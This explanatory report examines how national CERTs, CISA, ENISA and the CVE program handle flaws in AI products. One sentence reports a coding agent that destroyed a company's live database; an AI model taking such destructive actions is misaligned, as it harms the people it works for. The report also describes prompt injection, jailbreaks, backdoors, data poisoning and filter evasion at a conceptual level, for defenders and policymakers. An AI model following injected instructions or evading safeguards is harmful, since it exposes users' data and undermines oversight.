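# How national computer emergency response teams handle flaws in AI models

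## How computer emergency teams handle software flaws, and what is different about AI models

A national computer emergency response team (national CERT) is a government-backed team that warns a country about security flaws and coordinates its response to attacks. Many governments prefer the name computer security incident response team, or CSIRT. India has CERT-In, and in the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this work. Such teams rarely write the fix for a flaw, since usually only the maker of the product can. They depend on coordinated disclosure, a routine the software industry has developed over about thirty years. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, and both wait to publish it until a fix exists or an agreed delay has passed.

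The routine developed around programs that people write line by line. The behaviour of an AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, comes from billions of numbers (its weights), which a training process adjusts until the output is good enough. Some flaws in AI products are still ordinary bugs, and the routine works equally well for them. Other flaws lie in what the model has learned, and people disagree about whether the routine can work for those at all. Following one ordinary bug from start to finish makes the reasons easier to see.

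### One bug, from report to patch

React is a free code library, originally from Meta, that programmers use to build websites. On 29 November 2025 a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported a flaw in it through Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports. The flaw was in React Server Components, the part of React that runs on a website's server. React turned data from visitors back into program objects, a step called deserialisation, without adequate checks, so a stranger with no password could make the server run any code they chose.

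According to the timeline in React (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the report the next day, and a fix existed by 1 December. The React team then worked with hosting companies and other open source projects to test the fix and set up temporary protections while the flaw was still secret. On 3 December it released the fixed versions and the public warning together.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides this kind of work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, when users install the fix. CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA sponsors it, but it is not a national CERT. According to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, it has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It is most useful when a finder cannot get an answer from a vendor or when one flaw affects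 many vendors. Davidson reported directly to Meta, and React's timeline shows no outside coordinator.

The warning of 3 December carried an identifier, CVE-2025-55182, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program. Since 1999 the program has kept one public record for each vulnerability, so that people in different organisations know they mean the same one. CISA pays for the program and MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it under contract. Most identifiers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which may assign them within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give as examples software suppliers, open source projects, researchers, bug bounty providers and national CSIRTs. The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the supplier itself, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and that CNA declines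 or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root has to decide whether a vulnerability exists and find someone else to assign the identifier.

Several public bodies are Roots. ENISA's *Stepping up our role in Vulnerability Management* announced that the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined CISA, Japan's JPCERT/CC and companies such as Google and Red Hat in that role. If a supplier is not a CNA, MITRE acts as the authority of last resort, and it will accept a request from the finder if the supplier refuses to make one or does not answer. None of this was needed for React, because Meta is a CNA and supplied the record itself.

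The flaw also scored 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. CERTs could then issue advisories. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, published *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) on 4 December. It is short and takes nearly all its content from React's notice, including what the flaw allows, which versions have it and which to install. The Bangladesh government's team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, went further by advising people who could not update at once. Its *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)* recommended putting a web application firewall, a filter that inspects incoming traffic, in front of the vulnerable site and restricting who could reach the exposed part of it.

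In Help Net Security's interview *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is now an EU obligation*, ENISA official Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho was asked whom a mid-sized Croatian energy company should trust. He said it should combine these layers, using the identifier to establish which flaw is being discussed, the vendor's advisory to learn how to fix it, and the national team for local information, such as attacks on its sector or region.

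By 5 December attackers were exploiting the flaw, and CISA put it on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* required US federal agencies to deal with listed flaws by a deadline. The change log in NIST's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) shows that CISA first set the deadline at 26 December and four days later brought it forward to 12 December.

On 11 December, React (2025) disclosed further flaws in the same packages. These also affected the versions released as fixes on 3 December, so sites that had updated promptly had to update again. React says further disclosures are common after a critical flaw. This makes sense because a serious bug leads many more people to read the code around it.

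### The databases and their backlog

A CVE record can contain little detail when it first appears. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) to add more. Two days after Meta submitted the React record, NIST's analysts added the type of weakness, using a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). They also added a machine-readable list of the affected versions of React and of Next.js, a popular framework built on it. A company's scanning software can compare the list with what the company has installed.

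The EU has had its own vulnerability database, the EUVD, since 2025. ENISA's *Consult the European Vulnerability Database to enhance your digital security* describes three views of the data: critical vulnerabilities, exploited ones, and those that European CSIRTs have coordinated. The EUVD imports CVE records, vendors' advisories and CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and adds alerts from national teams, so it supplements the CVE program rather than competing with it.

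These databases are under heavy load. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff filled out nearly 42,000 records in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added details only to records that meet its priority criteria, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has supplied one. As a result, the only severity score for a flaw will often be the one from the vendor whose product contains it.

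Submissions have accelerated since. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. Flaws found with AI tools are different from flaws in AI models, but both take up the same analysts' time. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which is why a short list like CISA's is useful.

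The CVE system already struggles to describe ordinary products, which is a concern for any proposal to add AI models to it. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve CVE records, and *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports specialists' reactions. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, complained that a large and growing share of new records lacks any machine-readable name for the software concerned. The program had also come close to losing its contract in 2025.

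### What the process takes for granted

The React case went quickly because four assumptions held. First, the flaw was a discrete defect that a programmer could point to, a step in a few packages that handled outside data unsafely. The CVE Program's rules also treat flaws as discrete, since a CNA decides whether it has one vulnerability or two partly by asking whether a supplier could fix each without the other. Second, the flaw was reproducible, so Meta's researchers could check Davidson's report themselves within a day. Third, it belonged to named versions, so CERT-EU could write a useful advisory in a page. Fourth, a patch removed the flaw Davidson had reported, although other problems later turned up in the patched version, 19.0.1.

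Many ordinary software flaws break one of these assumptions. Some bugs appear only when two operations coincide, and an analyst may need many attempts to see one. CNAs should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and they have a tag for products that no longer receive fixes. CVE-2004-2761 concerns MD5, a method of fingerprinting data that became insecure as computers grew faster, and no update to any single product could repair MD5 itself. The CVE program has long included such exceptions, but a flaw in what a model has learned is harder to handle because it can break all four assumptions at once.

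### Three places where an AI product can fail

Much of an AI product is ordinary code with ordinary bugs. For instance, developers share models as files, and some file formats can hold program instructions as well as the model's weights. Someone who loads a malicious file runs the attacker's code before the model produces any output. This is unsafe deserialisation, the same type of weakness as in React, and the same process can deal with it. A developer corrects the loading code and releases a new version. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions CVE records for TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used libraries for building models, as examples of flaws in the components around a model.

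An application-level flaw is a weakness in the software that feeds a model, gives it tools or acts on its output. Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails tells the assistant to forward her other messages to an outside address. The model receives her request and the email as a single stream of text, and it may follow the email's instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The maker can change the application so that the assistant cannot send mail without her approval, and can release that change with a version number and an advisory, like any other. But the model still tends to follow instructions wherever they appear, so part of the cause lies outside the application. Cattell and colleagues cite an early case with a CVE ID, CVE-2023-29374, in which an attack through a language model let the attacker run code.

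A model-level flaw lies in the behaviour a model has learned, and it can exist even when all the product's code works as its programmers intended. In a jailbreak, for example, a chatbot trained to refuse help with certain crimes gives that help after a user rewords the request, perhaps as a scene in a story.

Flaws of this type are older than chatbots, and the early ones were handled inconsistently. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE ID. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter did receive one, CVE-2019-20634. An outsider could collect the scores the filter gave to many messages, use them to build a working copy of the model, and practise evading the filter on that copy. Cattell and colleagues find the Proofpoint flaw the less straightforward of their examples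 as a security matter, because copying the model takes so many scored messages. The remedy gave outsiders less information but did not change how the model judged emails.

### Why learned behaviour strains the process

In practice, the first problem is reproducing the flaw. A chatbot normally builds its answer by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a range of likely ones, so it can refuse a request once and answer it in full the next time. An analyst who tries a reported jailbreak ten times without success has not shown that the report was false. Cattell and colleagues argue more generally that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that a claim about them has to meet a statistical standard. Their example is a spam filter. Any filter is expected to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless to the vendor, while a report of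 an easy way to get any email past the filter is very useful. A wide range of reports falls between these two, and someone has to judge them case by case. A developer would consider some outputs unacceptable even if they occurred only once.

There is also no line of code to correct. Every answer depends on a large share of the model's weights, and engineers cannot yet reliably find and change only the ones behind a given jailbreak. The options that Cattell and colleagues list are much less precise: retrain the model, alter its architecture, or redefine its purpose. Retraining can teach a model to refuse a particular wording while a close variant still works, and it can change unrelated behaviour, so the flaw has no clear boundaries and "discrete defect" describes it poorly.

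Version numbers are a different sort of problem, which comes more from how companies sell models than from how models work. Most people use a model that its maker hosts and can change without notice. Users often cannot tell which version answered them, and after a change nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem. All hosted software raises this difficulty, and CVE records for hosted software are rare, though Cattell and colleagues note that they exist. Hosting also lets a maker protect every user at once by improving the model, whereas each React site had to install two rounds of updates itself. When people download a model and run it themselves, the version is definite and anyone can test it, but the maker cannot recall the copies.

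Several web frameworks inherited the React flaw because they included the same packages, and a single identifier and a single upstream repair covered them all. The CVE program's rules call for one ID when products share the vulnerable code and separate IDs when they don't. Rival chatbots share neither code nor weights, yet a jailbreak that works on one often works on others, probably because their makers train them on similar text by similar methods. A researcher who finds such a jailbreak may need to tell a dozen companies. Each will have its own partial remedy and timetable, and the first to publish may expose the others to attack.

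Cattell and colleagues want a separate disclosure scheme for AI, which gives them a reason to stress the differences between AI models and other software. They also define a flaw much more broadly than a security problem, as any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose, including bias against a group of people. But their observations about random output and invisible versions describe how these products work, and someone who rejects their scheme would still have to deal with both.

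### Measuring how often an attack works

A single demonstration proves little about a model, so testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total. Twelve successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 6%. This rate is often the main result of testing a model. People don't report it for a typical software bug because it would be close to 100% before the patch and zero after it.

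A flaw can be serious even if its success rate is low. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A script can easily make 300 attempts unless the model's maker notices and blocks the account.

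The same arithmetic makes a repair hard to confirm. An attack with a true success rate of 3% will fail 100 times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests, so a clean run of 100 attempts cannot rule that rate out. Real attempts are also not independent. An attack may succeed every time on some requests and never on others, and an average hides this. The measured rate also depends on who judges success, on the model's settings, and on whether a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that screens inputs and outputs, was switched on during the test. Two careful teams can therefore report very different rates for the same jailbreak.

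Suppose a maker retrains its model and an attack's success rate falls from 6% to 1%. Its users are safer, but the flaw is still there. A CNA can list a product in a CVE record as affected, unaffected or unknown, and none of these statuses shows that the attack now works less often.

There are four main views on how to handle flaws in AI models. The first is that the existing system for coordinating vulnerability reports, which includes CERT/CC and the national teams, can handle model flaws if some of its practices change. The second is that CVE identifiers should be reserved for the software around the model, which has versions to name and fixes to install. The third, held by Cattell and colleagues among others, is that AI flaws should have a reporting system designed for them from the start. The fourth is that no developer can fully fix these flaws, so effort should go into containing them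 by limiting what a model can access and monitoring how people use it.

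## What national teams have told the public about AI products

National CERTs publish four kinds of document about AI. Some warn that attackers use AI to find flaws, write malicious code or deceive people. Some report ordinary bugs in the software that AI products depend on. Others give general advice on using or installing AI safely. A team can also warn about a flaw in a model's behaviour, such as a jailbreak that works on a named chatbot. Unlike ordinary bugs, flaws in model behaviour are hard to handle with the usual identifiers, scores and patches, so it matters how often teams have warned the public about them.

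### India

Most of what CERT-In publishes has nothing to do with AI. According to *CERT-In* (2026), a profile by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, the team dealt with about 2.9 million incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories. A vulnerability note covers flaws in particular products, while an advisory may cover many of one vendor's products or a general threat. CERT-In published only 29 CVE records of its own in 2025, so most of its notes must have described flaws that a vendor or someone else had already identified.

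In 2023 CERT-In issued an advisory on applications built on language models. OpenGov Asia reported that the team described how the models could help with security work, such as reading logs and interpreting malware, and warned that attackers could use the same models against people and organisations.

By March 2025 CERT-In was also writing about weaknesses in AI itself. ThePrint's *Not all AI apps are safe; tech prone to attacks* quotes from an advisory in which the team described several types of attack:

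- data poisoning, in which someone alters a model's training data so that it learns wrong patterns
- adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer
- model inversion, which extracts sensitive information about the training data
- backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training
- prompt injection
- exploitation of hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes produce

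CERT-In treated prompt injection and jailbreaking as one attack that takes over a model's output and bypasses its safeguards. Security researchers usually separate the two, because the user carries out a jailbreak but is often the victim of a prompt injection.

The advice to users was to keep personal and sensitive information out of AI tools, sign up with an account not linked to their real identity, avoid relying on AI for critical legal or medical decisions, and check apps before downloading them, because criminals make fake AI apps that install malware. This advice is sensible, but it does little about most of the attacks on the list. For example, an anonymous account limits what a leak reveals about a user, but she still has no way to test whether the model behind the chatbot has a backdoor.

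A year later, CERT-In warned about attackers' use of AI in advisory CIAD-2026-0020, which it issued on 26 April 2026 and rated high-severity. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reports that the advisory covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5. CERT-In said these models can search large bodies of code for unknown flaws, write code to exploit them and run multi-stage attacks with little human help. It told organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, require a second proof of identity at login, and divide their networks so that an intruder cannot move around freely.

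This CERT-In advisory named two AI products but reported no flaw in either. Model makers generally train their models to refuse to help with attacks, so a criminal who wants their help may first need a jailbreak. CERT-In addressed its advice to the organisations that such a criminal might attack, not to the model makers.

The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) notes that the April advisory lacks the statutory force of the directions CERT-In issued in 2022. But regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as a benchmark, and CERT-In has sometimes required organisations to show that they followed the relevant ones.

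In May the team published a longer plan, CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). It includes deadlines for dealing with flaws, which CERT-In calls indicative:

| Type of flaw | What CERT-In expects |
|---|---|
| Attackers already exploit it, in an internet-facing or especially valuable system | Contain it at once; patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
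| Critical and exposed to the outside | Patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 1 day |
| Attackers already exploit it, in an internal system | Patch or mitigate within 1 day, unless other documented controls are in place |
| Critical, in a high-value internal system | Patch or mitigate within 3 days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate within 5 days |
| No patch exists | Isolate the system, restrict access, filter traffic, monitor more closely or switch off the feature until a remedy arrives |

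These deadlines are very short. In the React case, CISA's final deadline for US federal agencies fell a week after it listed the flaw as exploited. That deadline was binding, however, while CERT-In's shortest one applies only "where feasible".

CERT-In's advice for flaws with no patch suits AI models best. If a company's AI assistant follows instructions hidden in emails, the company can restrict the assistant or monitor it more closely without waiting for the model's maker to retrain it. But CERT-In intends these steps to be temporary, and a flaw in a model's behaviour may never be completely fixed.

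The blueprint also covers the security of AI systems themselves, in 16 areas. CERT-In tells organisations to counter prompt injection by validating and cleaning outside input, restricting what the AI is allowed to do, and testing it with hostile input. Cleaning is difficult because a malicious instruction can be an ordinary English sentence that a filter would not recognise as dangerous, so the restrictions probably help more. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, CERT-In wants defined permissions, continuous monitoring and an emergency shutdown.

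In one of the 16 areas, CERT-In goes well beyond ordinary software security and recommends that organisations assess their AI systems for bias, robustness and unsafe outputs, so it evidently considers model behaviour part of its subject. The blueprint gives an address for reporting incidents and repeats the rule that organisations must report them within six hours, but it has no procedure for someone who finds unsafe behaviour while testing another company's model.

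CERT-In names particular AI products most often in its vulnerability notes. *Latest Alerts*, a page where the Indian university IIT Jodhpur republishes CERT-In's notices, includes seven notes from May to October 2026 that mention Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents, so a flaw in it can expose a lot of private material.

In June, CERT-In warned in note CIVN-2026-0331 that a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could let an unauthorised attacker obtain sensitive information over a network. It linked to Microsoft's page for CVE-2026-54130 and told readers to apply the appropriate updates. The note gives only the product's name, whereas CERT-In's notes on the Chrome browser name the version that users need to reach. Microsoft runs most of Copilot on its own servers, so the instruction to update is of little use to an office that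 uses it through a browser and will usually have nothing to install.

Other notes cover Copilot together with different products. CIVN-2026-0231, from May, links to 13 CVE IDs. Its description mentions Copilot, but its list of affected software, which includes Windows and Office, does not. A reader would have to follow the links to learn which flaws concern Copilot.

The flaws behind these notes both have a CVSS score of 7.5, which counts as high, while Microsoft rates them critical on its own scale. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) concerns a missing authentication check in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) concerns a command injection, in which outside data can slip a command into a program. Both flaws have an official fix, and attackers were not known to have used either. EPSS, a statistical model, put the chance that attackers would exploit each flaw within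 30 days at below 1%.

CERT-In has also dealt with AI software that runs on customers' machines, where its usual advice works better. Storyboard18 reported that CERT-In had issued a high-risk alert about CVE-2025-64671, a flaw in the GitHub Copilot plugin for JetBrains programming tools. The plugin did not properly neutralise special characters when it ran commands, so a local attacker could run their own commands on a developer's computer. Developers could install Microsoft's update, as they would for any other plugin.

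### The United States

CISA took an early, general position on AI in August 2023, when its officials Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argued that AI is software and that its makers should follow secure-by-design practice, which means building security into a product instead of leaving it to customers. They wanted AI vulnerabilities to have identifiers such as CVE IDs. They also accepted that misclassification caused by a deliberately designed input differs in practice from the input-checking failures that security teams already know, even if the idea is similar.

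In January 2025 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, published an AI cybersecurity collaboration playbook. It asks companies to voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities that affect AI systems. A useful report explains what happened, how the company noticed it, which systems were involved and what the company has done so far. Since companies can share this information confidentially, CISA could learn about a model flaw and help deal with it without issuing a public advisory.

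CISA informs the public about flaws in named AI products mostly through its list of exploited flaws, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The catalog had 1,414 entries in September 2025, and very few of them concerned AI software. Two open source programs, Langflow and LiteLLM, have since appeared in it repeatedly. Langflow lets people assemble AI applications from ready-made parts. LiteLLM, made by BerriAI, is a gateway through which an organisation's programs send requests to models from different makers.

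CISA first added a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog in 2025, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. It added a LiteLLM flaw in May 2026. Attackers had begun using that flaw, which scored 9.3, at the end of April, according to Paganini (2026) in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*. In June, CISA added another LiteLLM flaw, a command injection with a score of 8.7, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*.

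Langflow returned to the list in July, in a batch covered by ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), and again in August. The August flaw, CVE-2026-9198, affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Like the React flaw, it was serious because an attacker without a password could run code on the server, in this case by combining several of the program's functions, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA added seven more exploited flaws on 2 September, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names LiteLLM among the affected products.

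Langflow and LiteLLM connect to models that other programs or companies run, so switching models does not fix flaws in Langflow or LiteLLM themselves. For a security team, these flaws are ordinary bugs, but they can do great harm because the two programs often hold the passwords and keys to an organisation's data and AI accounts.

CISA also restricts the list to flaws that have a CVE ID, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited them, and a clear action that defenders can take, such as installing an update. A jailbreak without a CVE ID would not qualify even if thousands of people used it every day. We therefore can't infer much about how much people exploit jailbreaks from their absence from the list.

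CISA has also issued guidance on AI agents with allied agencies. IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, listed joint security guidance on adopting agents in one of its 2026 digests, in an entry dated 4 May. Such guidance can help organisations that install agents decide what an agent may do, whichever product they buy, but it does not warn customers about a flaw in a particular product.

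### The European Union

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published its view of frontier AI in July 2026, after comments from the national CSIRTs. Nearly all of ENISA (2026) is about speed. AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack, and ENISA expects that attackers will sometimes have a working exploit before the vendor has a fix. It also expects that within 9 to 12 months, models anyone can download will be about as capable as the current frontier models.

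In one example from the paper, an organisation told ENISA that it had gone from about 80 CVEs in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it used frontier AI tools to find flaws, the figure rose to about 500 a day. ENISA warns that it, manufacturers and national CSIRTs may need more capacity to handle such an increase.

Volunteers who maintain open source software were already struggling to keep up with reports of flaws. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its disclosure programme in January 2026 for this reason, and many of the reports it had received were poor. According to ENISA, the quality of AI-written reports has since improved a lot. This means fewer poor reports but more real flaws to fix. Any team that invited the public to report jailbreaks would add to this work.

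ENISA also quotes other European teams with similar concerns. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, writing about Anthropic's Mythos, argues that the speed of AI agents removes the advantage defenders had when they found a flaw privately. Coordinated disclosure depends on that advantage. If an attacker's AI can find the same flaw within days, keeping it secret protects users for much less time.

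CERT-EU is more worried that AI models can combine several minor flaws into a working attack. ENISA warns that teams can therefore no longer treat low-risk flaws as harmless. Ireland's team asks organisations to review which systems they own and whether the makers still support them. Belgium's team points out that Europe's supply chains include many small firms, which have less capacity to respond.

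Faster patching also carries risks. ENISA says that in many organisations the committees that approve changes are too slow to counter an automated attack, so some providers may have to let updates install automatically. A faulty update could then break important systems before anyone had checked it. Similarly, CERT-In's 12-hour target may force a company to choose between missing the deadline and skipping its tests.

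ENISA says little in the paper about the models themselves. It wants developers to train them to be "structurally constrained (stronger than a guardrail)" and to make sure they suggest secure code, but it does not explain how such a constraint would work or who would check it. ENISA also proposes common EU benchmarks for evaluating advanced models. These would mainly measure how well a model can carry out attacks, so a model could score low and still be easy to jailbreak.

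The EUVD's coverage of AI products depends largely on the CVE records it imports. One example is CVE-2026-24307, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw published in January 2026 that could disclose private information. *CVE-2026-24307* (2026), a page on the website of the Luxembourg response team CIRCL, shows a score of 9.3 and classes the flaw as improper checking of input. It also labels the product as an exclusively hosted service, which means Microsoft runs it for its customers.

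CISA added its own judgments to the record, for use in a decision method called SSVC. It had found no exploitation and did not think attackers could automate an attack, but it expected a successful attack to have total technical impact. The record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026), is detailed but gives only a dash for the affected version. As a result, a company's scanning software has no version to compare with what the company uses, and no one outside Microsoft can tell from the record when the service became safe.

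Another Copilot record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), is better in this respect because it lists the affected versions of the Android app, those before 16.0.19815.10000, so users can check their phones. Microsoft describes the flaw as "AI command injection", which probably means that someone could plant instructions for the model to follow. But the record classes it under CWE-77, the general code for command injection, so anyone searching by type would find it among thousands of bugs in programs that contain no AI. Only the word "AI" in the summary suggests that a model was involved.

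### Other countries

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, which runs the national team CERT-FR, published a risk analysis of AI in February 2025. CERT-In and other foreign agencies signed it. According to India's Press Information Bureau, the analysis argues for managing AI according to risk and considering the whole supply chain. It gives organisations that build or adopt AI high-level advice about risks and does not report flaws in particular products.

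The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, like CERT-In's advisory of April 2026, describes AI models as tools that attackers may use, and the flaws it advises fixing are in other software. It warns that frontier AI can find subtle flaws in large bodies of code faster and more widely than human reviewers can. Its first recommendation is to fix all critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems.

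Agencies in Thailand and the United Arab Emirates have published notices about ordinary bugs in AI software. ThaiCERT relayed CISA's findings on Langflow and LiteLLM to readers in Thailand within days, which is easy when both teams use the same CVE IDs. The UAE Cyber Security Council issued an advisory on two Langflow flaws that IBM had disclosed. One of them, CVE-2026-10561, had the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and let an attacker without a password run code on the server.

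Japan's IPA has published the most varied material on named AI products, in digests of recent events. One digest has entries from June 2026 on SearchLeak, a one-click theft of information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, and on new flaws in Langflow. It also covers a code repository that looked harmless but led an AI agent to give an attacker remote control of the machine, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits what the chatbot can connect to.

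An earlier digest from IPA describes a coding agent that destroyed a company's live database. This can happen without an attack, so many security teams would call it an accident rather than a vulnerability, though the difference would hardly matter to the company. The entry is closer to a warning about AI behaviour than most of what national teams publish. But IPA is not a national CERT, and its digests summarise news for readers to learn from and do not require anyone to respond with a fix.

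### How the documents compare

Many people think that most of these publications concern AI-assisted attacks or ordinary bugs, and that few concern model behaviour. The table sorts each document by its main subject. The severity column gives the rating of a particular flaw. The table omits IPA's digests because each covers several kinds of event.

| Team | Date | Document | Kind | CVE ID | Severity rating | Fix |
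|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | 2023 | Advisory on AI language applications | Attacker's tool | No | No | No |
| CERT-In | March 2025 | Advisory on generative AI | Advice | No | No | No |
| CERT-In | Around the end of 2025 | Alert on GitHub Copilot plugin | Ordinary bug | Yes | High | Yes |
| CERT-In | April 2026 | CIAD-2026-0020 on frontier AI | Attacker's tool | No | High, for the threat as a whole | No |
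| CERT-In | May 2026 | Blueprint | Attacker's tool, with advice on securing AI | No | No | Deadlines only |
| CERT-In | May to October 2026 | Seven notes that mention Copilot | Ordinary bug | Yes | 7.5 for two of the flaws | Yes |
| CISA | August 2023 | Statement on secure-by-design AI | Advice | No | No | No |
| CISA | January 2025 | AI collaboration playbook | Advice | No | No | No |
| CISA and allies | 2026 | Guidance on AI agents | Advice | No | No | No |
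| CISA | 2025 to September 2026 | Six entries for Langflow and LiteLLM in the exploited list | Ordinary bug | Yes | 8.7 and 9.3 for two of the flaws | Yes |
| ENISA | July 2026 | Paper on frontier AI | Attacker's tool | No | No | No |
| CERT-EU and the Dutch, Irish and Belgian teams | 2026 | Four statements that ENISA quotes | Attacker's tool | No | No | No |
| ANSSI | February 2025 | Risk analysis of AI | Advice | No | No | No |
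| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | 2026 | Advisory on frontier AI | Attacker's tool | No | No | No |
| ThaiCERT | June to August 2026 | Three notices on Langflow and LiteLLM | Ordinary bug | Yes | 8.7 for one of the flaws | Yes |
| UAE Cyber Security Council | 2026 | Advisory on Langflow | Ordinary bug | Yes | 10.0 | Yes |

The impression is correct for these documents. Of the 32 documents counted separately, 18 concern ordinary bugs, 9 concern AI as an attacker's tool, and 5 give general advice. None is mainly about a flaw in a model's behaviour. There are many bug notices partly because teams issue a short one for almost every flaw, whereas a long paper like ENISA's appears once. If each row counts as one, attacks and bugs still make up 11 of the 16, but advice rises to almost a third.

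Some of the sorting is uncertain. CERT-In's 2025 advisory and its blueprint both discuss model behaviour but don't report a specific flaw. The Copilot notes are harder to sort because one or more may involve prompt injection that the records describe as an ordinary bug. Even if both CERT-In documents and all seven Copilot notes were counted under model behaviour, the total would be 9 of 32, still a minority.

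The documents are also not a random sample. India has more rows than any other country, and the Copilot notes come from one university's selection of CERT-In's notices. The British and German national agencies have published statements specifically on prompt injection. CERT/CC, which is not a national CERT, has issued notes on jailbreaks, and China has set up separate databases for AI vulnerabilities. Public bodies do sometimes deal with model behaviour, but these examples are few compared with the steady flow of notices about bugs.

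The last three columns of the table help explain why. The documents that point to a fix are exactly those with a CVE ID. Teams like CERT-In and ThaiCERT mostly pass on what vendors and CISA have published, and a vendor usually announces a flaw when it has an update to offer. A jailbreak in a named chatbot would be too specific for a general paper on AI risks, and a standard vulnerability note about it would have no version to list and no update to recommend. A useful warning would have to state which product is affected, how often the attack works and what customers can do in the meantime. None of these 32 documents does that for a flaw in a model's behaviour.

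## The view that existing vulnerability coordination can include model flaws

Unlike the national teams, CERT/CC has published warnings about flaws in what AI models have learned. The first, in 2020, concerned a class of machine-learning systems, and two more in 2025 concerned jailbreaks of named chatbots. CERT/CC staff argue that coordinated disclosure can work for AI flaws if security teams and AI researchers both change some habits.

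A coordinator helps most when one flaw affects many companies, as jailbreaks often do. Coordinated disclosure also doesn't strictly depend on a patch. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes it as a loop in which someone who finds a vulnerability keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell. CERT/CC expects most flaws to end in a patch or a changed setting. But even when nobody can fix a flaw, a coordinator can still alert other makers and their customers, who may not know about it.

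### The 2020 note on classifiers

In March 2020 CERT/CC published note VU#425163 on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs by whose face they show. Many classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights slightly to reduce its errors. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can influence the inputs to such a classifier can make it give any answer the attacker wants. For an input the model labels one way, the attacker can find a slightly different input that it labels another way.

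CERT/CC's examples include spectacle frames that fool facial recognition and stickers on a closed road course that made a Tesla change lanes. An attacker needed anywhere from seconds to weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

CERT/CC called this a flaw in the algorithm, so it named no product and notified no vendor. It knew of no practical solution. It advised training models on examples of such attacks, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out, and surrounding the model with other protections. It also warned that two other proposed defences, preprocessing the input and hiding the information attackers use to find a weak point, fail against an attacker who knows about them. Although no patch existed, that warning could help someone considering a product that relied on either defence.

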